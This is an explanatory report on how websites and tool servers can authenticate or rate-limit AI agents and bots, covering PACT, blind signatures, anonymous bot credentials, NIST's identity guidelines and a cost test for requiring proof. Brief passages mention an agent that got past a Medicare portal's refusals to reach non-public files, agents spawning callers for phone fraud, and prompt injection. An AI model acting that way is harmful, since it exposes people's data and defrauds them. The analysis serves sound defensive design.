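In December 2025, Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, proposed Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) in a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), according to a W3C digest (2025). On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would develop PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify and submit it for standardisation.

Mozilla's *PACT*, a technical description of the design, starts from the observation that bots do most of their harm through volume, such as by posting spam, trying millions of stolen passwords or flooding a site with requests. To prevent this, a site only has to know that each visitor stays within a limit. Many sites instead rely on CAPTCHAs, puzzles that bots now solve faster and more reliably than people, or ask visitors to log in or switch off their privacy tools. Many also block every agent they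 detect, because they can't tell an agent that serves one person from one of thousands working for a spammer.

As Moltbook showed, per-visitor limits fail if anyone can create new identities for free. PACT therefore relies on things that are already scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* gives the example of a VPN, which hides its customers' network addresses by sending their traffic through shared ones. Sites often block these addresses because some of the traffic is abusive. If the VPN company could vouch for each subscriber, a site could limit abusive subscribers individually and admit the rest.

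Earlier designs relied on hardware. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have had each device certify its browser and operating system to websites. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, give Apple devices a limited supply of one-time tokens that websites accept as a sign of a genuine device. Mozilla objects that both designs let manufacturers decide which software may use the web, though it has a stake because sites could use such a system to exclude its browser.

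### One agent's visit, step by step

PACT has three roles. The client is the software that visits a site, such as a browser with an agent in it. The anchor already has a relationship with the user and vouches for the client. The moderator sets and enforces the limit for a site, and is often the site itself. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026), by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, describes how the roles fit together. Meunier also co-wrote Web Bot Auth.

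Suppose the job seeker subscribes to a VPN and has an agent in the browser compare fares. One airline acts as its own moderator and trusts 20 anchors, including the VPN company.

1. The user logs in to the VPN company's website, and the company gives the browser a few endorsements. Each one shows that the company vouches for the holder.
2. A week later, the agent opens the airline's website. The airline asks for a credential and lists the 20 anchors it trusts.
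3. The browser has no credential for this airline yet, so it redeems an endorsement. It proves that one of the 20 anchors issued the endorsement but doesn't reveal which.
4. The airline checks the proof and records the endorsement's one-use number, so nobody can redeem it there again. It then issues a credential with a hidden balance of 50 visits.
5. On each visit, the agent presents the credential and proves that the balance is above zero. The airline learns only whether this is true, and returns a new credential with one visit fewer.
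6. If the agent behaves well, the airline can add visits to the balance. If the agent starts trying stolen passwords, the airline can reduce the balance or decline to return a credential.

In this example, the agent uses its user's own credentials, so the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. The airline can't tell from the credential whether the person or the agent is visiting, so this approach would not have given Amazon the disclosure it wanted from Comet. Alternatively, an agent's operator can run its own anchor and vouch for its agents. A site can then decide separately whether to accept them.

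### How a site can check an endorsement without recognising it

PACT builds on Privacy Pass, a protocol developed in 2018 to spare people from repeated CAPTCHAs when they browse through Tor, a network that hides their IP addresses. A Privacy Pass issuer signs each token without seeing it, often with a blind RSA signature, so it can't recognise the token when someone uses it.

The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the 7th power and divides by 33. The remainder is the signature. To check a signature, anyone can raise it to the 3rd power and divide by 33. The remainder should be the number signed.

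1. The client chooses a serial number, 5, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7.
2. The issuer signs 7 and returns the result, 28.
3. The client divides 28 by its blinding number to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5. (14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.)

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the website will see 5 and 14. Other serial numbers with different blinding numbers could have produced 7, so the issuer and the website can't match their records even if they work together. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which keeps anyone from working out the secret number.

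PACT's designers want every step to be unlinkable. Nobody should be able to connect the endorsement the VPN company issued with the one the browser redeemed, or one visit to the airline with the next. Schlesinger and colleagues want this to hold even if someone records the messages now and analyses them later with a powerful quantum computer.

Blind signatures still reveal who signed, because the website has to know whose key to check. An endorsement from a clinic's website, for instance, suggests that the user is a patient there, and the combination of anchors that vouch for a user could identify them. PACT therefore adds issuer blinding, which lets the client prove that one of the 20 anchors signed the endorsement without showing which. Roughly, the client supplies one answer for each anchor's key. It can fake 19 of them, but the set passes the check only if at least one is based on a genuine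 signature. The website can't tell which answer is genuine.

The protection depends on the number of real anchors. A site that trusts only one learns who vouched for the visitor, and a dishonest site could pad its list with anchors that don't exist. A site could also use the hidden balance to recognise users, by giving each one a different starting balance and then counting how many credits it can deduct, one at a time, before the balance runs out. Clients are therefore supposed to limit how often they present credentials during one visit.

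Other information can identify the user even if the cryptography works. The airline still sees the visitor's network address and browser details, and may guess that a visitor presenting a credential is the one to whom it issued a credential a second earlier. When the agent buys a ticket, the airline also learns the passenger's name. PACT would therefore protect the job seeker while the agent compares fares at many airlines, but not at the airline where it books.

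### Anonymous Bot Authentication: approved but unnamed bots

PACT's designers started with people and their browsers. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies similar methods to bots, including crawlers that don't serve any particular user. The aim is to let sites control automated traffic without letting them favour one operator over another, which Web Bot Auth would allow. The site learns that an approved bot is calling, but not which one.

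An operator registers its bot with an anchor, which publishes its requirements. These might include a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. The anchor then signs an endorsement that the bot can use at any number of sites. At each new site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid endorsement without revealing the endorsement itself. These proofs take a lot of computing, so the bot produces only one per site and gets a credential that takes less computing to use for later requests there.

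Since the site never sees the endorsement, a bot could try to redeem it repeatedly and get a fresh allowance each time. To prevent this, the proof includes a value, known as a nullifier, that the bot computes from a secret in its endorsement, the moderator's domain and the current time window. The proof also shows that the bot computed the value correctly, so it can't substitute another. If each site is its own moderator and the window is a week, one bot might produce these values:

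| Where the bot redeems its endorsement | Week | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| shop.example | 1 | 7F2A | Accepted |
| shop.example, second attempt | 1 | 7F2A | Refused as a repeat |
| news.example | 1 | C319 | Accepted |
| shop.example | 2 | 04BE | Accepted |

The shop notices the repeat because the value is the same, but the shop and the newspaper can't match the bot's visits because they receive different values.

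*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a version for PACT that apparently leaves out the domain, as Rescorla and Barnes point out. If a client used one endorsement at both sites in the same week, it would show them the same value, and they could link its visits by comparing lists. The MoLE draft has a second kind of endorsement that avoids this problem because the client uses a new one with each moderator. That would suit a person who visits a few new sites a day better than a crawler that visits thousands.

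### What anonymity allows and what it rules out

Rescorla and Barnes list which common aims of websites their system can and can't serve:

| What the site wants to do | Possible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each bot's requests | Yes | The site can refuse a credential whose allowance has run out |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as non-profit status or payment | Yes | The anchor checks the condition before it endorses a bot |
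| Tell bots from people | Sometimes | It works if the anchors that endorse bots don't also endorse people |
| Block or admit one particular bot | No | All bots with the same anchor look alike |
| Audit what one bot has done | No | The site can't link a bot's visits |

A site could get finer control by accepting many anchors with narrow requirements. But if an anchor has endorsed only three bots, the site can tell that any visit with that anchor's endorsement comes from one of those three. Rescorla and Barnes therefore warn that privacy gets worse as the rules become more detailed.

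Suppose an approved bot starts copying every review on a shop's website. The shop can stop the bot when it reaches its limit, but can't complain to the operator or block the operator's other bots. The anchor can't identify the bot either, because it can't link the visit to an endorsement it issued. By contrast, the identity binding that Chan and colleagues describe lets an intermediary reveal the responsible party after an incident.

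Anonymous authentication is therefore useful where harm comes from many requests that are each harmless alone, but it is a poor choice where a single request can do serious damage. If OpenAI's agent had used it at the Medicare portal, Services Australia would have learned only that an approved bot had reached the files.

### Clear Human Web: a person behind every client

An attacker with enough money can buy a thousand subscriptions and get an endorsement for each. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) proposes using government identity documents instead, which are much harder to collect. This is a form of proof of personhood, which shows that a real person is behind an account or request. The European Union requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet holds identity data that the state issues once per person.

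In Porcelli's design, the wallet proves to an issuer that the user has such data, without disclosing a name or any other detail. The issuer then signs a fixed number of blind tokens, which expire after a set period. A participating website takes one token for each session and learns only that a trusted issuer signed it.

If a site accepts several issuers, a person can open at most N = k₁ + k₂ + … sessions in one period, where each k is the number of tokens one issuer gives each person. If the site limits each session to R pages a minute for T minutes, the person can fetch at most N × R × T pages in that period. For example, if two issuers each give a person 30 tokens, and each session allows 10 pages a minute for 30 minutes, the maximum is 18,000 pages.

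People may let agents spend their tokens, and the site can't tell whether a person or an agent is reading. An agent without a person behind it gets no tokens, so participating sites block it unless it enters as a declared bot. Declared bots, such as search crawlers, identify their operators through Web Bot Auth, and each site chooses whether to admit them. A company that runs an agent for its own purposes would therefore have to identify itself to get access. Under PACT or Anonymous Bot Authentication, the same agent could remain anonymous as long as an anchor vouched for it.

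The design also shuts out people who have no European identity wallet or no device that can run one, unless someone else vouches for their software. A government can stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data, though it can't see which sites the person visits.

Porcelli's limit doesn't yet work as intended. The issuer recognises a returning user by a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but the current wallet design lets users delete a pseudonym and create another, so someone could collect a new batch of tokens under each one. Porcelli acknowledges this and says the limit won't apply to each person until wallets allow only one pseudonym per person at each issuer.

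### Power over who gets in

If most sites trusted the same five large companies as anchors, anyone without an account at one of them would face more puzzles and refusals. Mozilla recognises this danger. A site that can't see which anchor vouched for an abusive visitor has trouble telling which anchors are reliable, so it may trust only well-known ones.

The designers' main reply is that no central body picks the anchors. Each site chooses its moderator and each moderator chooses its anchors, so a new anchor can start with a single moderator that trusts it. Mozilla also proposes that clients send encrypted reports showing the total abuse that comes through each anchor, without revealing which anchor any one visitor used. This would address the problem directly, but the section on it in the MoLE architecture is still a placeholder.

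Visitors without an endorsement could still get a credential by solving a CAPTCHA or creating an account, as they do now. Since bots are now good at CAPTCHAs, sites would have to give these visitors a very small allowance or also let attackers in. Sites might also gradually stop serving people without credentials. To discourage this, Schlesinger and colleagues want clients to randomly ignore some requests for an optional credential, so that sites keep getting legitimate visitors who don't present one. This would not stop sites from making the credential compulsory.

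The pressure towards large moderators is harder to address. Suppose 100 sites each allow 50 visits, and an attacker has an endorsement to redeem at each. The attacker can make 5,000 visits if every site has its own moderator, but only 50 if all the sites share one moderator that accepts a single endorsement. A moderator that serves many sites also sees more behaviour, so it can judge visitors better. The MoLE architecture lists this advantage of scale as a remaining risk.

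Anonymous Bot Authentication also tends toward having few anchors. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few endorsements for most of the web, which is easiest when there are few anchors to endorse them. They compare this to the small number of companies that certify websites' identities for browsers. A large company that delivers traffic for many sites could also run its own anchor and refuse to endorse particular operators. Anonymity prevents a site from singling out a bot, but it doesn't help an operator that no anchor will endorse.

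### Starting allowances and cheap registration

Issuer blinding forces a moderator to give every newcomer the same starting allowance. Suppose the airline trusts both a bank and a free email provider. It might want to give the bank's customers 500 visits and the email users 5, because attackers can open hundreds of email accounts. But it can't see which anchor vouched for whom, so it has to base everyone's allowance on the weakest anchor.

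Schlesinger and colleagues express the risk as X × E, where X is the number of requests an attacker can make with each endorsement before losing access, and E is the number of endorsements the attacker has. With 300 email accounts, an attacker could make 150,000 visits if the starting allowance were 500, but only 1,500 if it were 5.

Mozilla replies that the restriction applies only at the start, because a moderator can raise the allowance of a client that behaves well. This helps people who return to the same site, but an agent that checks 40 airlines once each may never earn a higher allowance at any of them. A shared moderator would solve this by counting good behaviour at one airline towards access at the others, but it would also increase concentration. With Anonymous Bot Authentication, a site normally sees which anchor vouched for a bot, so it can instead set a different limit for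 each anchor, though it then learns a little more about the bot.

Easy registration would undermine either system. Rescorla and Barnes accept that low standards would let one bot obtain several credentials. They leave sites to choose anchors with strict enough requirements. But strict requirements don't help if an attacker steals an anchor's signing key and can create unlimited endorsements.

### Selling access to others

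Anonymous credentials are also easy to sell, because neither the seller nor the buyer has to give a name. Porcelli cites Idena, a network that tested whether its members were human. Some members sold access to their keys, and 23 parties controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022.

Technical limits can make selling a credential less useful. The draft *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) says that credentials with hidden balances prevent several people from using the same credential at once. A site can also end the buyer's access by declining to renew the credential, but the buyer can still use up the remaining balance and can buy credentials from many sellers.

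Porcelli argues that sellers give up part of their own allowance. With one token per person, they would sell their only appearance on a site during that period. That is a real loss for someone who uses the site, but a person who never buys concert tickets loses almost nothing by letting a ticket dealer's agent use their allowance at a ticket shop. Researchers have designed stronger deterrents, such as tokens that reveal their owner after too many uses or that let a buyer steal the seller's secret. The Privacy Pass standard includes neither.

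### What works today

Privacy Pass is widely used. Apple uses it to let customers reach its private AI servers and its browsing relay without linking their activity to their identity, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. Mozilla notes that these services work partly because a small number of companies agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them. PACT has to work among sites and anchors without such an agreement.

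PACT was not yet live on 31 July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*). At the end of October, Porcelli still listed PACT and MoLE as an announcement and a set of individual drafts. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss MoLE, but the list is not a working group. Most of the privacy and security analysis in the protocol draft consists of to-do lists, and its designers say they may still add or remove whole protocols.

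Anonymous Bot Authentication is also an individual draft, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not yet had significant security analysis. Porcelli's design uses existing web standards, but it can't start until the European wallets are available and an issuer has registered under rules that apply from 24 December 2026.

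## NIST's risk assessment for online services: when authentication can be left out

Anonymous credentials reduce what an agent has to reveal, but a service's operator first has to decide whether to ask for any proof at all. NIST publishes a method for making that decision. It wrote the method for services that people log in to, so operators have to adapt it for agents.

### How the assessment works

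Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set out the method in a document also known as SP 800-63-4. US federal agencies must follow it for their online services, apart from national security systems, and companies may follow it voluntarily. It has five steps:

1. Describe the service, including its functions, its data, its groups of users, and everyone who could suffer if an impostor got in.
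2. For each group of users, rate the harm an intruder could do with that group's access.
3. Use the rating to choose an assurance level, which sets how strong the proof must be.
4. Check how that level would affect privacy and legitimate users, and whether it suits the threats the service faces. Adjust it if necessary and record the reasons.
5. Keep measuring the results, and revise the decision when they or the service change.

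The second step covers at least five kinds of harm: failure to do the organisation's work, damage to reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. The organisation rates each as low (limited effect), moderate (serious effect) or high (severe or catastrophic effect), or marks it as "none". It then combines the ratings, for example by taking the highest.

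Rating each group separately can lead to different requirements within one service. On a tax website, a citizen checks one return, a tax preparer files returns for many clients, and an administrator decides who gets access. An intruder could do far more damage with the administrator's login than with the citizen's. A break-in can also harm people who never use the service. For example, an intruder who breaks into the controls of a water treatment plant could harm everyone who drinks the water.

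The combined rating leads to one of three levels of authentication:

| Harm | Level | Proof required | Typical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | One factor, such as a password | No personal information, though the service may save preferences |
| Moderate | 2 | Two different factors, such as a password and a device | A person's own information |
| High | 3 | A key that nobody can copy off its device, plus a second factor | Highly sensitive information or many confidential records |

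The fourth step lets the organisation depart from this table. For example, if the users of a payment application lack the documents for a strict identity check, the organisation may accept weaker documents and review transactions more closely. Cost is not a formal part of the assessment, but an organisation that changes a level or its controls to save money must record that in writing.

### Services that need no login

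According to Temoshok and colleagues, a service needs authentication if it gives access to personal information, protected information or user accounts. A service that offers none of these can leave out the login, but the organisation must document that decision. By this rule, the open customer database that Zhou and colleagues found should have required a login, while the open weather servers that Censys found don't need one.

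The guidelines treat identity proofing, or checking who a person is, separately from authentication. A service can skip identity proofing if it needs no personal information to operate, or if believing what users say about themselves would do little harm. It can then offer anonymous or pseudonymous accounts, so a user can log in with strong authentication to an account that has no real name attached.

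A service may still need the second level of authentication when the likely harm is low, if users can see personal information. A US executive order also requires more than one authentication factor wherever an organisation gives citizens access to personal data through digital applications.

Some users may also need less proof than a system's overall rating suggests. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the web edition of this part of the guidelines, gives the example of a payment system that handles sensitive financial data. The system as a whole may rate as moderate, but people who pay as guests may need less proof because they have no stored account for an intruder to take over. An agent that buys a single article for its user is in much the same position, as long as the payment is valid.

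NIST also suggests dividing a service so that its less sensitive functions require less proof. The operator of a shop's tool server could leave product search open and authenticate only the tools that show or change orders. This is often better than one rule for the whole server, which would either burden people browsing or leave orders exposed.

### What the method leaves out about agents

The guidelines don't cover software agents. Their glossary notes that a "subject" can generally be a device or a piece of software, but adds, "In these guidelines, a subject is a natural person." Temoshok and colleagues also state that they don't explicitly address authentication between machines, or access to APIs (interfaces through which programs use a service) on a person's behalf. An agent that calls a tool server for its user is accessing an API on that person's behalf.

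NIST's ratings of harm apply easily to agents, because a stolen customer list does the same damage whoever copied it. Its authentication levels are harder to apply. Two factors protect a person because a thief who learns the password still lacks the phone, but an agent may keep its password and key on the same machine, so a thief who breaks in gets both. Operators have to look for equivalent protections for agents, such as tokens tied to a key in secure hardware.

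The method also considers only what an intruder could do by getting past the identity checks. It doesn't rate the damage a legitimately authenticated agent could do by following instructions hidden in a web page, so that risk needs a separate assessment.

NIST's newer work on agents leaves another gap. Its February 2026 concept paper lists the *Digital Identity Guidelines* among the documents NIST plans to apply to agents, but the project will at first cover only agents inside companies, which have more control over those agents and the systems they use. The first phase won't deal with "external agents from untrusted sources", so it leaves out the agents from unknown sources that call public tool servers. Later phases could cover agents that serve the public or individuals.

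The project is still at an early stage. In November 2026, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it, was still inviting comments and had not yet published a draft project description, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which help organisations that have already chosen to issue tokens. The industry group FIDO is working on credentials for consumers' agents that are tied to the user's identity, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases. For now, the operator of a public service has to make the judgement without official guidance on agents.

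### Payments and contact with people

One proposal for where to require proof predates most of today's agent protocols. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, argue that IDs are most warranted where an AI system can have a large effect on the world, and give financial transactions and contact with people as examples. (Chan also led the later paper on identity binding.)

When agents make payments, an ID would let a bank or seller turn away an agent it has reason to distrust and investigate one that caused a loss. Chan and colleagues are discussing significant sums, so their reasoning might not apply to a small purchase.

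Contact with people matters because an agent can persuade someone to do what it cannot do itself, such as read out a security code or let a stranger into a building. The paper therefore names telephone services, messaging services and websites that hire people for small tasks as places where IDs could be useful.

Chan and colleagues describe a scam in which a user tells an agent to defraud people by telephone. The agent creates several others, possibly hosted by different companies, to make the calls. The telephone service records each caller's ID, which links to the ID of the agent that created the caller. When victims complain, investigators can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could often do this by tracing network addresses, so the IDs might only save time, and that the scammer could run agents without IDs. The telephone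 service could refuse to connect such agents, which works only because the scammer needs the service to make the calls.

The paper recommends limited experiments with IDs rather than requiring them everywhere. For example, a payment service might continue to serve agents without an ID but set a lower rate limit for them. This is a sensible compromise for small payments, but it suits large ones less well, since a rate limit doesn't help if the first transfer empties the account.

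The size of an agent's possible effects is a better guide to whether it needs authentication than how capable or independent it is. A simple script with permission to move money can do more damage than a highly capable agent that can only read forecasts. Both of the paper's examples are actions, but reading can be just as harmful. An agent can copy a customer database without paying or contacting anyone. NIST's list of harms covers this case because it includes unauthorised access to information.

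### What needless authentication costs

Requiring authentication can create a new risk, because credentials can be lost or stolen. An open weather server has no keys to steal, but if its operator starts issuing them and charging by usage, a developer who leaves a key in a public file may have to pay for a stranger's requests.

Accounts also create records about people. Registration usually collects at least an email address, and the server can then link each lookup to an account. A year of weather lookups may show where someone lives and when they travel. Temoshok and colleagues list the theft of information collected for identity checks as a risk that an identity system itself introduces. Leaving out a user's name removes only part of the risk. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activity could help others identify its user, and that a government could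 force the company running the agent to reveal who the user is.

Weak IDs can also harm innocent people. If an attacker's agent uses someone else's ID to send spam, the investigation leads to that person, who may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

Registration burdens small developers more than large companies. If an agent uses 30 tools and each requires 20 minutes of registration, its developer spends ten hours registering before the agent does any work. A company hardly notices that, but a student may give up. People who run agents on their own computers could be locked out altogether if services accept IDs only from established companies. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for any website to get the certificate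 it needs for encrypted connections.

Authentication causes delay as well. An agent that finds a useful new tool halfway through a task may have to wait until its user is available to open an account, and the user may decide the tool isn't worth the trouble. NIST requires organisations to consider legitimate users who give up in this way, and recommends tracking failed logins, abandoned identity checks and calls to the help desk. Tool server operators could track similar figures for agents, though they could easily miss agents that leave without registering.

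### A test for whether proof is worth its cost

An operator can compare these costs with the harm that authentication would prevent. Let p₀ be the probability of harm in a year without proof, p₁ the probability with proof, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the yearly cost of requiring proof. The operator should require proof if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

For the weather lookup, the harm is a flood of requests that runs up the hosting bill, and for the customer database, it is a stranger copying the records. The proof in both cases is an API key.

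| | Weather lookup | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm without a key | 20% | 30% |
| Probability of harm with a key | 8% | 3% |
| Loss if it happens | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss prevented each year | $600 | $108,000 |
| Yearly cost of requiring keys | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Result | No key | Require a key |

For the weather server, the cost is $1,000 for the operator's time and $4,000 for the time of 400 developers, who each spend 15 minutes registering, valued at $40 an hour. An operator who looked only at the server's own budget would miss the developers' share, which is most of the total.

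The estimates needn't be precise. With the other figures unchanged, requiring a key for the database is worthwhile if the loss would exceed about $44,000. Requiring one for the weather lookup is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about $42,000, more than eight times the estimate. An operator who is unsure of a figure can use the same method to check whether a realistic error would change the decision.

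The test also works for choosing between measures. Suppose a rate limit costs the weather operator $100 a year and lowers the probability of a costly flood from 20% to 10%. The limit prevents an expected loss of $500, so it is worth having. If adding keys then lowered the probability only from 10% to 6%, they would cost $5,000 and prevent another $200 of expected loss.

For the database, suppose a token that names the user would lower the probability of harm from 3% to 2% and cost $10,000 a year more than a key. If agents can only read records, the token would prevent an expected loss of $4,000, so it isn't worth the extra cost. If they can also delete records, and the loss could reach $2 million, the same reduction would prevent an expected loss of $20,000, so the operator should require the token.

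The estimated loss has to include harm to others. An operator who counts the cost of restoring a database, but not the harm identity theft does to customers, will require too little proof of identity. A security team may require too much if its managers blame it for every breach but never for users who give up at the login page.

Authentication can also be useless even when the possible loss is very large. If the main danger is that an agent with valid credentials will be deceived, the loss is equally likely with or without authentication (p₀ = p₁), and the operator should spend the money on narrower permissions.

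Under NIST's method, operators first choose a level based on how bad the harm would be, without multiplying by a probability. They consider the likelihood of an attack mainly in the fourth step, the threat assessment. This makes the method easier to apply, since few operators have reliable figures on how often agents attack services like theirs. It is also safer where lives are at stake, because a small error in a tiny probability could change the result of the multiplication. The cost test is more useful for ordinary services, where the usual mistake may be requiring a login that protects very little.

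### When low stakes are misleading

NIST tells organisations to consider scale as well as the harm to one person. In its examples of danger to health and safety, several low-impact events can together count as a moderate impact, and several moderate ones as a high impact. Scale also matters for expense. If one request costs the operator a tenth of a cent, a million cost $1,000, and an agent that sends 12 requests a second reaches a million within a day. The operator should therefore assess the most that one party could do in a month, including a party that uses many agents, though the remedy is still to limit volume.

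Harmless records can also become sensitive in combination. Suppose a company has open tools for its staff directory, its meeting-room calendar and a list of the conferences its managers will attend. An agent that reads all three can work out that the finance director will be on a plane on Thursday afternoon and which assistant will be at work. A fraudster could then email the assistant in the director's name and ask for an urgent payment. A person could already have worked this out by hand, but an agent can do it for a thousand companies overnight.

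Existing rules don't settle who may see such a combination. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to determine the sensitivity of data an agent has aggregated, and whether the user has the right to see the combined answer. Requiring a login at each of the three tools would not be enough, because an agent with permission to use all three could still combine their results. The company has to assess the tools together, and may decide to publish the conference list only after the event.

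Servers also tend to gain functions after launch. The weather server may start with forecasts, which need no login. Its operator then lets users save their home address, and a year later adds a tool that sends storm warnings by text message to any number the caller supplies. The server now holds personal information and can contact strangers, but it may still allow access without a login. Agents that fetch the current list of tools can find the text-message tool as soon as it is added.

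NIST warns that new functions, new uses of data and new threats may require an organisation to repeat parts of the assessment. For a tool server, a practical safeguard is to keep each new tool closed until someone has assessed it, even if the other tools are open.

A machine that serves public content may also hold more sensitive data. The Medicare portal offered public statistics, but the agent that got past its refusals reached non-public files. An operator judging whether a service is low-stakes should consider everything a visitor could reach if the software failed.

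### From open access to approval of each action

An operator who has done this assessment can choose from a range of requirements. The choice belongs to each function and not to the agent, since one assistant might do all six tasks in this table in an afternoon:

| Requirement | What the service checks | Everyday task |
|---|---|---|
| Open and read-only | Nothing | Look up a shop's opening hours |
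| Rate-limited | The number of requests from each network address | Look up tomorrow's weather |
| Anonymous token | That the agent has some of its allowance left | Read a support forum about an illness |
| Named operator | Which company or person runs the agent | Phone a restaurant to book a table |
| Delegated user authority | Who the user is and what they have allowed | Move a meeting in the user's calendar |
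| Approval per action | That a person has approved this exact action | Pay the first invoice from a new supplier |

Opening hours are public and the same for everyone. The shop wants as many people as possible to see them and can serve them from a small file at almost no cost, so even a rate limit would add little.

A forecast is also public, but the server may have to compute it or buy it from a supplier, so heavy use costs money. Limiting requests from each network address takes little effort and stops most accidents, such as an agent stuck in a loop, but it won't stop someone who rents thousands of addresses. If that becomes expensive, the operator can later require stronger proof of identity than an address.

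Bulk copying would do more harm at the illness forum, because its members have written about their health. The forum needs a limit that an operator can't escape by changing addresses. But a named login would reveal to the forum which patients are reading, so an anonymous token fits best. Until ordinary websites can use such tokens, the forum could offer pseudonymous accounts, which hide a reader's name but let the forum link that reader's visits.

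An agent's call to book a restaurant table takes up a person's time and a table. A prankster's agent could fill every restaurant in a city with false bookings, so the restaurant needs to know whom to complain to and whose calls to block. It doesn't need proof of the diner's identity, since people have always been able to book under any name. As with identity binding, the telephone service could keep the operator's name on file and disclose it only after abuse.

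A calendar is personal, so besides the operator's name, the service has to know whose calendar it is and whether that user has allowed this agent to change it. It doesn't need to ask the user about every change, because a meeting moved by mistake is easy to move back. The permission should cover only the calendar, and a company might exclude meetings with people outside the company.

The new supplier's invoice needs the most proof. The payment may be impossible to reverse, and the account number on the invoice may belong to a fraudster. An agent acting on a false invoice would still present valid delegated authority. A person can phone the supplier on a known number before approving the payment. Once the supplier is established, the company could let the agent pay the usual monthly amount to the same account without asking, and require approval again if either changes.
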